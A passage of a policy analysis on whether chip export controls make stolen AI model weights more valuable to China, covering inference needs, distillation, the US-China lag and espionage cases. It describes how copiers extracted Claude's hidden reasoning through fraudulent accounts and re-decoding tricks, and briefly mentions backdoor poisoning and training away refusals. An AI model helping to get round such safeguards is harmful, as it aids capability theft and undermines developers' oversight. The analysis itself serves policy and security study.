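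These are DeepSeek's own figures for a model it adapted closely to Huawei's hardware. A stolen American model would probably run less well, at least at first. If its developer had stored the weights in a 4-bit format for Blackwell chips, the thief might have to convert them to 8 bits and use twice the memory, because the 950DT is weak in 4-bit arithmetic. The financial comparison is also incomplete because DeepSeek hasn't disclosed what it pays for chips, electricity or maintenance. UDN reports a Deutsche Bank estimate that DeepSeek's gross margin on the Ascend is about 80%, but the bank warned that Huawei may charge DeepSeek less than other customers.

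DeepSeek has made the switch easier for others by publishing its code. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies the chips and basic software, and DeepSeek supplies the models and engineers that make them useful. The December release includes the core of a working inference system, but a full online service also needs components such as storage for earlier text and load balancing (UDN, *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*). Some of the code works only on the Ascend 950 series (TechRadar, *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools*), so it won't help a thief with older Huawei chips.

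### Which uses the shortage limits

The next table gives four hypothetical uses of the illustrative trillion-weight model. The first row comes from the two-server calculation, and the others use the range of 220 to 1,000 tokens a second per H100e.

| Use | Example | Tokens a second | H100e needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence or cyber operations | 100 long conversations at once | 3,500 | 16 |
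| Government or military deployment | 100,000 staff, a tenth of them active at once | 500,000 | 500 to 2,300 |
| National consumer service | 200 million people, 20,000 tokens a day each | 46 million | 46,000 to 210,000 |
| Automated research | A million agents working at once | 50 million | 50,000 to 225,000, plus experiments |

Sixteen chips are within reach of almost any Chinese institution. C4ADS found more than three times that many restricted chips in the public contracts of universities and research institutes alone. Sixteen chips fill two servers, which could generate about 300 million tokens a day. An intelligence service using the model to look for software flaws could examine thirty programs a day at 10 million tokens each. Each program would cost about $25 if a chip rents for $2 an hour, or $100 at the cent per thousand tokens that RAND gave as an upper limit for GPT-4. If the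 work took a hundred times as many tokens, the service would need 1,600 chips to keep the same pace, which is still a small number for a government.

A deployment across a ministry or a military command would need at most a few thousand H100e. Huawei's site at Horinger alone has 81,000. Corvino estimated for ChinaTalk that about 45,000 H100e go to surveillance, military-adjacent and industrial AI, though this is the figure he is least sure of. If he is right, the deployment in the example would take 1% to 5% of that capacity. The new American limit on renting chips abroad could block one this size in Malaysia, but the Chinese government would want to keep it in China anyway.

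The chip shortage begins to matter when the model is offered to the public. The consumer service in the example could take between a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of the 237,000 H100e in Corvino's estimate for all Chinese inference. Casual users add little. He estimates that 300 million of them need about 1,000 H100e in total, but at the rate he uses for business customers they would need about 16,000. The lower figure makes sense only if they mostly use small models, and a stolen frontier model wouldn't be small.

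Chinese companies already have chips serving their own models, so a company that replaced its model with a stolen one of the same size would not need more. A chip shortage would stop it from serving a much larger model, or from serving the many new users a better model could attract. The company could instead use the stolen model to train a smaller one to offer the public, which would also make the theft harder to detect.

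Automated research could use almost any number of chips, because AI agents need them both to run and to carry out the experiments they propose. Experiments and other development work already take up most of a developer's research compute, so a large team of agents could soon run short of chips for testing its ideas. Even 10,000 H100e could run between 44,000 and 200,000 agents, far more than the number of researchers at any AI company. But an American developer with sixteen times as many chips could run sixteen times as many agents and experiments with the same model.

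Inference is much easier than training to divide between sites, as Ord notes, so it suits China's scattered supply of chips better. A thief could run agents on a mixture of Huawei and Nvidia chips in many small data centres. Large experiments would still need big, uniform clusters, which are scarcer.

Whether export controls make theft more or less valuable therefore depends on how the stolen model is used. No realistic tightening would stop a Chinese intelligence service from getting sixteen chips, or even a few thousand. For spying, cyber operations and most government work, tighter controls can lengthen the head start from theft without limiting what the thief can do with the model, so the fourth premise holds for those uses. For a mass consumer service or automated research, a shortage of chips could cancel the benefit of a longer head start. The shortage most limits AI research, the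 main purpose of the theft in *AI 2027*.

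## Why steal weights if outputs can be copied and open models downloaded?

A Chinese company that wants the abilities of a new American model can buy access to it, under a false name if necessary, and train its own model on the answers. A Chinese company or ministry can also wait until someone publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good. The time saved by theft therefore depends on how soon the fastest alternative, whether copying, an open model or independent training, would provide similar abilities. If copying provided the same abilities within weeks, theft would save almost no time, however short of chips China was.

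American companies have spent heavily on keeping intruders away from their weights. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that distillation gets around those defences because it doesn't require the weights. Most Chinese developers also publish their best models, according to 80,000 Hours, so when one of them copies an ability from an American model, everyone else, including the Chinese government, can soon download it for free.

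### How copying works

The copier sends a large collection of tasks to the American model (the "teacher"), saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model (the "student") to write the rest. At each position in the text, the student adjusts its weights to reduce

−log *s*(*y*),

where *y* is the token the teacher wrote and *s*(*y*) is the probability the student gave it. The copier sees only the chosen token, not the full probabilities that a thief could compute, so it needs many more examples to learn the same thing.

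The teacher can also help less directly. CNAS describes developers using American models to invent new exercises, remove errors from training data and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most for long tasks, because judging whether a student has correctly translated a whole codebase into another programming language takes a very capable model, while any program can check a sum.

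Distillation works best on skills that the teacher model learned through reinforcement learning. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article also reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek's strongest model.

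Copying a model's outputs captures less of the model than stealing its weights does. The copier must start with a good base model, trained on its own chips, and that model learns only from the tasks the copier thinks to set. The original model may refuse some requests, and its developer hides most of its reasoning. A thief gets the whole model, including abilities that nobody has tested yet.

However, theft is more demanding than copying in that a thief who uses a stolen model to generate training data has to run it on Chinese chips, while a copier's queries run on American ones.

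### What American companies have disclosed

Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China, so companies there that copy Claude's outputs go through resellers that manage thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 such accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) named more companies and gave much larger numbers.

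| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

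The September figures add up to about 190 million. Anthropic's count for Alibaba had risen quickly. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic put it at 28.8 million since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either Alibaba copied much more over the summer or Anthropic had earlier missed much of its copying.

Most of the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek got around a stronger defence, in which Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. They saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

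Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some came from users who would presumably have objected to Anthropic receiving their data, including one it considers likely to be linked to the Chinese military.

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, whom CNAS cites, estimates that the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At the same average length, 190 million exchanges would contain 1.8 to 4.8 trillion tokens, or between a twentieth and a seventh of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. A thief generating that much text with a stolen model, at 220 to 1,000 tokens a second per H100e, would need 0.5 to 6 million H100e-hours. The top of that range is almost as many as V4-Pro's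 final training run used. The thief would probably need fewer, since part of every exchange is the customer's prompt.

OpenAI made similar claims to the House Select Committee on the CCP in February. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect OpenAI models' outputs automatically and hid behind third-party routing services to get past OpenAI's restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its models but didn't say who was behind it.

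The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that China denies its companies extract capabilities from American models. Heffernan reports that the Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Several leading Chinese developers also reject the claim that distillation explains their progress.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and the company has a commercial interest. But two of its American competitors have described much the same behaviour, and ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seemed to assume that such copying happens when he banned his own AI division in July from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that paraphrased him as saying that distillation only replicates what Claude can already do. Large-scale copying almost certainly happens, but how much it helps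 is harder to establish.

### How far behind China is

Most estimates of the American lead are based on how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best current Chinese model. Epoch AI makes this comparison with its Capabilities Index.

The result shifts with release dates. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on another index in July 2026, shortly after its release, but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, the Associated Press reports. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives 152.0 to GPT-5.2 Pro and 144.6 to DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out ten days apart in December 2025. At the extremes of their confidence intervals, the gap could be less than 2 points or more than 16.

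The table also includes estimates from Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported by NDTV, and from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* The ChinaTalk estimate accounts for models that American companies have finished but not released.

| Comparison | Lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
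| Best open-weight and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | NDTV |
| Best Chinese and American models, IFP's estimate | 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Best Chinese and American models, including unreleased ones | About 9 months | ChinaTalk |

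Most 2026 estimates put the lag for released models at four to seven months. The British institute had put it at six to ten months for most of 2025, so the lag seems to have narrowed before the defences and export rules of late 2026.

The time a thief would save depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this gap has to be forecast. It equals the backward-looking gap if both sides keep their present pace. If Chinese progress is about to slow, the backward-looking figures understate the time theft would save.

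### Does distillation account for the difference?

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should put American companies about thirteen months ahead. According to ChinaTalk, it also estimates that distillation could erase about six and a half months of that lead, based on the little experimental evidence there is, including DeepSeek's use of its R1 model to train smaller ones. The remaining lead of about six and a half months matches the test results.

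DeepSeek's distillation results are less convincing than they look, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model, R1, so it could read all of the model's reasoning, and the student models were small. Nobody knows whether the gain is as large when a company trains a frontier model on answers it obtained through fraudulent accounts. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, says that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has.

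The thirteen months are also uncertain. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a tenfold advantage would give a lead of only about ten months, and a sevenfold advantage less than nine. Epoch AI estimates that the American advantage in all AI computing power delivered since 2022 is sevenfold. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) discusses a tenfold handicap and notes that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured lead to account for unreleased models. If the true lead is about nine months and the relevant advantage is sevenfold, the compute gap explains the whole lead, with no shortfall to attribute to distillation. That combination is unlikely, because training compute is a better measure than total compute and the American advantage in it is larger, but it shows how much the result depends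 on the inputs.

Other advantages of coming second could fill the same gap. ChinaTalk calls following a leader "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. A follower can learn from the leader's published and proven methods, and can buy last year's specialised training data for a fraction of its original price. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that following is worth somewhat more than six and a half months, with distillation accounting for only part of that. Chan told Congress that distillation can improve models only so far and doesn't fully explain Chinese progress, pointing to published Chinese research that American researchers regard as original.

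Test results can't easily separate these explanations. Chinese models come closest to American ones in coding and technical reasoning, and lag further behind on abstract puzzles. One would expect this pattern if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to copy. But CNAS notes that companies with few chips would produce the same pattern by concentrating on the skills customers pay for.

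ByteDance may provide the best natural experiment, because it has far more chips than the Chinese start-ups but gave up distillation. Zhang acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind, Hindustan Times reports. The article appeared in October, before the restrictions on overseas rental, so those restrictions can't explain why ByteDance was falling behind. This is one executive's judgement, reported second-hand, but he had little to gain by saying it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

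Distillation probably accounts for several months of the difference, and six and a half is a plausible upper estimate.

### What copying does to the value of theft

By IFP's figures, stealing a model and getting it to work within a month would save China about twelve months compared with training alone. It would save about five and a half months compared with what Chinese companies actually do, which includes copying outputs. For a ministry that would be content with the best open-weight model, the saving is closer to three months. Copying and downloading therefore remove at least half of the time that theft appears to save.

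If copying a model's outputs, known as distillation, is the fastest alternative to theft, the effect of export controls on the value of theft depends on how distillation helps. It might let a company match any American model a fixed number of months after release, regardless of how many chips the company has. Tighter controls would then add nothing to the time saved by theft, and the stronger objection, that they don't matter to a thief at all, would be right. But if distillation multiplies a company's effective compute, the controls keep their full effect. 80,000 Hours says that distillation is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. On that assumption, a company with a sixteenth of the American compute performs as if it had a quarter and is about six months behind. Halving its chips reduces that to an eighth and puts it about nine months behind. The controls add three months,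 as they would if the company had never copied anything.

The multiplier better describes how companies use distillation. They still have to train a large base model, run reinforcement learning on top of the copied answers and test the result, all on their own chips. Anthropic also argues that restricting chips limits the scale of both distillation and ordinary training, though it wants tighter controls and so has a reason to say this. The fixed delay better describes a small model that learns one narrow skill from a teacher model, since almost any developer has enough chips for that. So the fifth premise, that no easier route gives the same capability as soon, holds in a weaker form. An easier route exists and gets China perhaps halfway, but it is slower than theft, and the chip shortage slows it further.

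### The defences of late 2026

American companies have since made copying harder. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes saved answers less useful for training. With Claude Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for making the model reveal its reasoning. It can demand proof of identity from customers it finds suspicious, and it tries to link accounts to a particular company so that it can ban them together.

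Anthropic has also begun charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. Hindustan Times reports that the measures may cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue.

Early results look impressive. Anthropic says that copiers now collect 90 to 99% less data. OpenAI says that testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to less than 1%. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the change.

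Even a large percentage reduction can leave many exchanges. A tenth of 190 million is 19 million, more than the total in the February disclosure. A hundredth is 1.9 million, over twice the number of examples used to triple the small DeepSeek model's mathematics score. Anthropic found that distillation could give significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. The remaining exchanges may be less useful without the reasoning, but the companies also keep everything they saved before the defences improved.

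Copiers can adapt. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and students trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers see each action Claude takes on their machines, such as editing a file or running a test, and can check the finished code by running it. Chinese developers can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards.

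If the defences stopped distillation completely, the lag would eventually return to about thirteen months and the saving from theft to about twelve, based on IFP's figures. Tom's Hardware reports a possible future lag of nine months, which would mean that the defences and the rental rule together had undone less than half of what distillation gained. In either case, a company that protects its outputs makes its weights more worth stealing, so it needs to protect both.

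### Models that outsiders cannot query

The argument for theft is strongest for a model that only a small group can use, because copying a model's outputs requires access to it. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, neither of which is open to the public. This is why Lohn remarked that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it could do.

Safeguards can also prevent some of a public model's abilities from being copied. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, the most capable Claude model on general release, but gave up because Anthropic's restrictions spoiled the results. It switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because its employees thought their safeguards were weaker. Stolen weights would not have included the filters Anthropic runs around its models, and a thief could have trained away any remaining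 refusals.

But restricting a model's outputs on one subject may not fully prevent others from copying its abilities in that subject. Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyber operations even when the copied exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. A Chinese developer might therefore get some of Mythos's abilities by copying less restricted models.

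Mythos seems to have kept its lead over Chinese models for at least four months. CNAS was already warning in early June 2026 about what Chinese hackers could do with Mythos's cyber abilities, and in the autumn 80,000 Hours still expected China to need some months to build a model as good. Chinese spies who stole Mythos in June could have used it against unpatched software throughout that period.

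American companies also keep ordinary models to themselves before releasing them, which ChinaTalk estimates adds about two months to their true lead. A thief who took such a model on the day its developer finished it would have it about eight and a half months before Chinese companies caught up by their usual methods. If setting it up took a month, the theft would save seven and a half months.

Longer safety testing would raise that further. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American companies held each new model back for another six months. The gap between released models might hardly change, because Chinese companies would be copying older models, but the gap between what American companies have and what China has would grow. By IFP's figures, waiting for the release and then copying would take more than fourteen months from the day the model was finished, while training without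 copying would take thirteen. Theft would then save about a year, and China's chip supply would again determine the fastest alternative.

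## Do tighter chip controls make theft more likely?

Chip controls can make stolen weights more valuable without leading to more attempts to steal them. A government that is already doing all it can to get the weights won't try harder just because they would save it another three months. People who warn that the controls encourage theft often treat higher value and more attempts as the same claim, but the evidence that attempts will increase is much weaker than the evidence that the weights become more valuable.

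### From value to attempts

A spy agency that weighed costs and benefits would attempt a theft if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *r* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the weights, *C* is the cost of the operation, *r* is the chance that the victim identifies the thief, and *L* is the damage that follows. Chip controls mainly raise *V*.

By the rough estimates given earlier, a capable Chinese developer might save 30 to 55 million H100-hours by stealing a model instead of developing its equal, worth $60 million to $110 million at $2 an hour. Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times their original price. If computing time carries the same markup, the saving rises to between $90 million and $220 million. With a one-in-ten chance of success and no risk of punishment, it would be worth spending up to $6 million to $11 million on a theft without the controls, and up to $9 million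 to $22 million with them. The controls would change the decision only for operations that cost too much to be worthwhile without them but not with them.

A state might also want a model to find software flaws, and the price of chips doesn't measure the value of that ability. If it is worth billions, the state would try to steal the model with or without export controls.

Spy agencies also have other targets. The controls make chip designs and chipmaking methods more valuable to China, and may raise their value more than that of weights, so espionage could increase without exposing the weights any more than before. Some spying may also target the controls themselves. 80,000 Hours cites a New York Times report that US officials believe China recruited a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive to gather information and possibly push for sales of the best chips to China. The allegation is unproven.

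The chip shortage hurts Chinese companies, but a state is more likely than a company to steal well-guarded weights. For the controls to cause more theft, the Chinese government would have to treat its companies' shortage as its own problem.

### The case that controls cause theft

ChinaTalk wrote that whether the November 2026 rental rule would lead to more theft "remains to be seen". Its advice that American companies need better security applies either way, because each successful theft undoes more of the American lead when the controls are working.

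In its April 2026 report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on the CCP made the stronger claim that Chinese companies turn to evasion, deception and unauthorised access where American law actually restricts them. The committee took the growing number of thefts as a sign that China is "increasingly desperate" for restricted technology.

The committee said it was using "steal" in a broad sense. Its examples include smuggled chips, shell companies that order chips from foreign factories, unauthorised servicing of chipmaking machines, and distillation, none of which is theft of model weights. Chip smuggling is also a crime only because the controls exist, so more cases would be expected after 2022 even if China were no more desperate than before. The committee also attributed the increase to low penalties and underfunded enforcement agencies. It did show that companies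 look for alternatives when the law blocks one option, but it documented only alternatives that companies can arrange themselves.

Sun (2026) explained how controls might strengthen the motive in a Lawfare article, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*. Chinese cities subsidise computing power and pay more if it comes from Chinese chips. Beijing's Yizhuang development zone, for example, refunds 40% of a company's computing costs on Chinese chips and 30% on others. When export controls make foreign chips scarce, companies rely more on this subsidised supply and so have more reason to follow the state's priorities. They then use every available route, including distillation, to reach the performance that earns them further support. The distillation leads Washington to tighten the controls again.

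Sun's argument supports only part of the incentive claim. He described distillation as "not primarily an act of espionage", and acknowledged that companies may do it simply because American models are easy to reach. He expected companies that could no longer distil to also turn to lawful routes, including open models and their own research. He also expected the cycle to break down if Chinese chips became too weak to train a competitive model, because the subsidies would stop producing results. That is also when a stolen model would save the most time, so a government might then find theft more attractive than anything its subsidies could buy.

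### What China wants from American AI

Lohn, who leads a team at Georgetown University that studies AI and cybersecurity, told Congress's US-China commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. He thinks the two countries have different goals. American companies want the most capable system at almost any cost, in the hope that it will replace large parts of the workforce and eventually improve itself. China wants its models to be widely used, and gives away ones that are cheap and good enough for most tasks. These undercut American companies and reduce the influence that the United States would have as the world's supplier of AI. He warned Americans not to assume that China is as fixated as they are on having the most capable system.

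The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) supports this account, finding in a joint November report that giving away model weights is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. But it also lists near-frontier performance, along with low cost and the freedom to customise, as a reason American companies adopt Chinese models. A country competing for wide adoption therefore can't fall too far behind the frontier. It could use a stolen model to train a cheaper one and give that away.

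Beijing's refusal of legal H200 chips also suggests its leaders are less desperate than the Select Committee thinks, though the committee reported that Beijing at first approved some purchases. Lohn took the lack of sales by April as a sign that the Communist Party cares more about building up Chinese chipmakers than about avoiding shortages.

This is good evidence that Beijing will give up some capability now for independence later. It is weaker evidence about weights, because a supplier can cut off chips, software updates and repairs in a crisis, but nobody can recall a copied file. A government that fears dependence might therefore prefer stealing a model to buying chips.

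Lohn mentioned a reason for the party to distrust stolen models too. Researchers have planted hidden triggers in a model using as few as 250 documents, and leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models trained to copy the company's product. A Chinese ministry would have to worry that an American model contained something similar. The ministry could first test the model on an isolated network, and a team using it to find software flaws could check each flaw directly. The concern would therefore matter more for a public service than for espionage.

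Lohn said China's motives for theft are now growing because of the restrictions on Mythos, the advantage the best models offer in cyber operations, and the companies' lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws. He didn't cite chip controls, and the lists would attract even an intruder with no interest in the weights.

### Espionage before the controls

Chinese spying on American technology began long before the chip controls. Lohn traced it to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defence contractors more than twenty years ago, and to Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to limit hacking for commercial gain. Lohn remembers optimism then but hears less of it now. He sees hacking as one of several ways the Chinese Communist Party acquires technology, alongside buying data and recruiting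 experts.

The best-known AI case also began before the controls. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, allegedly started copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The US announced its first broad chip controls that October, and he continued until May 2023. The controls may have made the files more useful to him, but they can't explain why he started.

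These cases show that China didn't need chip controls as a reason to spy, but the controls may still have affected how much it spied and what it targeted. Measuring that effect would require a count of attempts against AI companies before and after each rule change, and no such count is public. Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because the models became much more valuable over the same years, so attempts would probably have risen even without the controls.

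Tighter chip controls may affect when a state steals weights more than whether it prepares to. Placing an agent in a company can take years, and a government that plans ahead would start before it knew how scarce chips would be. It can decide much faster when to use that access. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, China's leaders face this choice and wait for a better model before stealing one.

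### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Nobody has publicly confirmed one in the year since, and the known thefts involve other secrets.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. The files covered Google's chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. They would have helped someone build a system for training models, which a country under chip controls would want, but the charges didn't involve weights. In 2023 Ding founded a Chinese company whose pitch described Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI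 files and a China startup*.

The Select Committee called Ding's conviction the first in the United States for AI-related economic espionage. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage counts for lack of evidence but let the seven trade secret counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, Hess reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

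In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a Saudi engineer at OpenAI with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing describes his regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI company, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. OpenAI has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, which summarises an article from Vox.

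The same article describes two intrusions that had no reported link to a foreign state. Hackers who look for weaknesses to report them got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours. A start-up founded by former US government employees reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages in less than twelve hours. Neither group is known to have taken weights, but a former OpenAI researcher told Vox that internal messages like these can reveal how a company trains its models.

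Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told NDTV that staff had warned for years that foreign governments could get sensitive information with relative ease. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one of the five said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. Jacob Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies are inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. This is a former employee's estimate and isn't tied to an identified case.

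### Why the lack of public cases proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice the theft. If it does, it may keep quiet, especially if it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Governments often classify what they know about foreign spying. The House Homeland Security Committee's report, for example, has a classified annex, though outsiders can't tell whether it concerns theft. A thief can also hide a stolen model by using it privately or training another model on its answers.

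The Ding case shows how hard it is to prove a state's involvement even after investigators have found the thief and the files. The judge ruled that prosecutors hadn't shown that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Ding applied to a government-backed talent programme later in 2023. An intrusion from abroad would usually leave less evidence than Ding, an employee, left in his cloud account.

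A short calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of chip smuggling comes to light. If the same were true of weight theft, the chance that a theft happened and stayed hidden would be 0.30 × 0.75, or 22.5%, and the chance that none happened would be 70%. After hearing of no confirmed case, that person should lower the estimate from 30% to

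0.225 / (0.225 + 0.70) ≈ 24%.

With a detection rate of 80%, the estimate would fall to 8%. A rate that high is plausible if a company openly sold a stolen model, since customers would probably notice the resemblance, but not if a spy agency kept the model on two servers. The public record is therefore better evidence against commercial use of stolen weights than against their use in espionage.

### What follows for policy

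People who favour chip controls usually want better protection for weights too, and a simple model shows why the two go together. Suppose China would be *m* months behind without theft and one month behind with a stolen model. If *q* is the chance that it steals a given model, then

expected American lead = (1 − *q*) × *m* + *q* × 1.

China now lags by about six and a half months, and doubling its computing power would cut that lag by about three months. The table compares the expected lead in months under the present controls and under sales that doubled China's supply.

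| Chance of theft | Present controls | Looser sales | Lead gained from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Chip controls and security against theft each add more to the lead when the other is stronger. Reducing the chance of theft from 50% to 20% adds about 1.7 months to the lead under the present controls, but only 0.75 months if chip sales are less restricted.

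Tighter controls would shorten the lead only if they made theft far more likely. If the chance of theft were 20% under looser sales, the controls would have to raise it above 64%, and there is no public evidence of an effect that large. Critics can use the same table to argue that controls are self-defeating if companies guard their weights poorly, and they are right that controls would add nothing to the lead if theft were certain. But the model leaves out the number of copies a thief can run, which the controls limit even after a successful theft.

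A more serious problem for supporters of the controls is that any increase in the motive to steal would come long before the defences are ready. The November rental rule took effect three days after its release. Companies can make some security improvements quickly, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. It adds that private companies lack the classified intelligence that governments have about who is attacking them.

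Lohn would make security a condition of public support. AI companies want energy, water, financing and relief from regulation, and he thinks Congress should first demand assurances that they can protect the technology, so that the benefits don't go to China. He also suggested that the US cybersecurity agency CISA might be able to impose binding standards on AI developers, as the transport security agency did for pipelines and railways. Companies may not tighten security enough on their own. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense.

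This incentive is an argument for selling China more chips. The sales would reduce its motive to steal to some extent, because theft would save less time if Chinese companies could train an equal model sooner. But they would certainly shorten the American lead, while the theft they are meant to prevent might never happen. The Select Committee cited Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, as evidence against the sales because he said that the purpose of importing chips "is to catch up better".

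Loosening chip controls might not reduce the motive for theft much either. Sun pointed out that it would give Chinese companies better hardware but leave in place the subsidies that reward catching up. It would not reduce a spy agency's interest in a model that no outsider can use, and it would have no effect if Beijing kept turning the chips away.

The Select Committee supports a bill, the SCALE Act, that would tie chip exports to what Chinese factories can already mass-produce. Sales under that limit would add little to China's ability to train models, so they would also do little to make theft less attractive.
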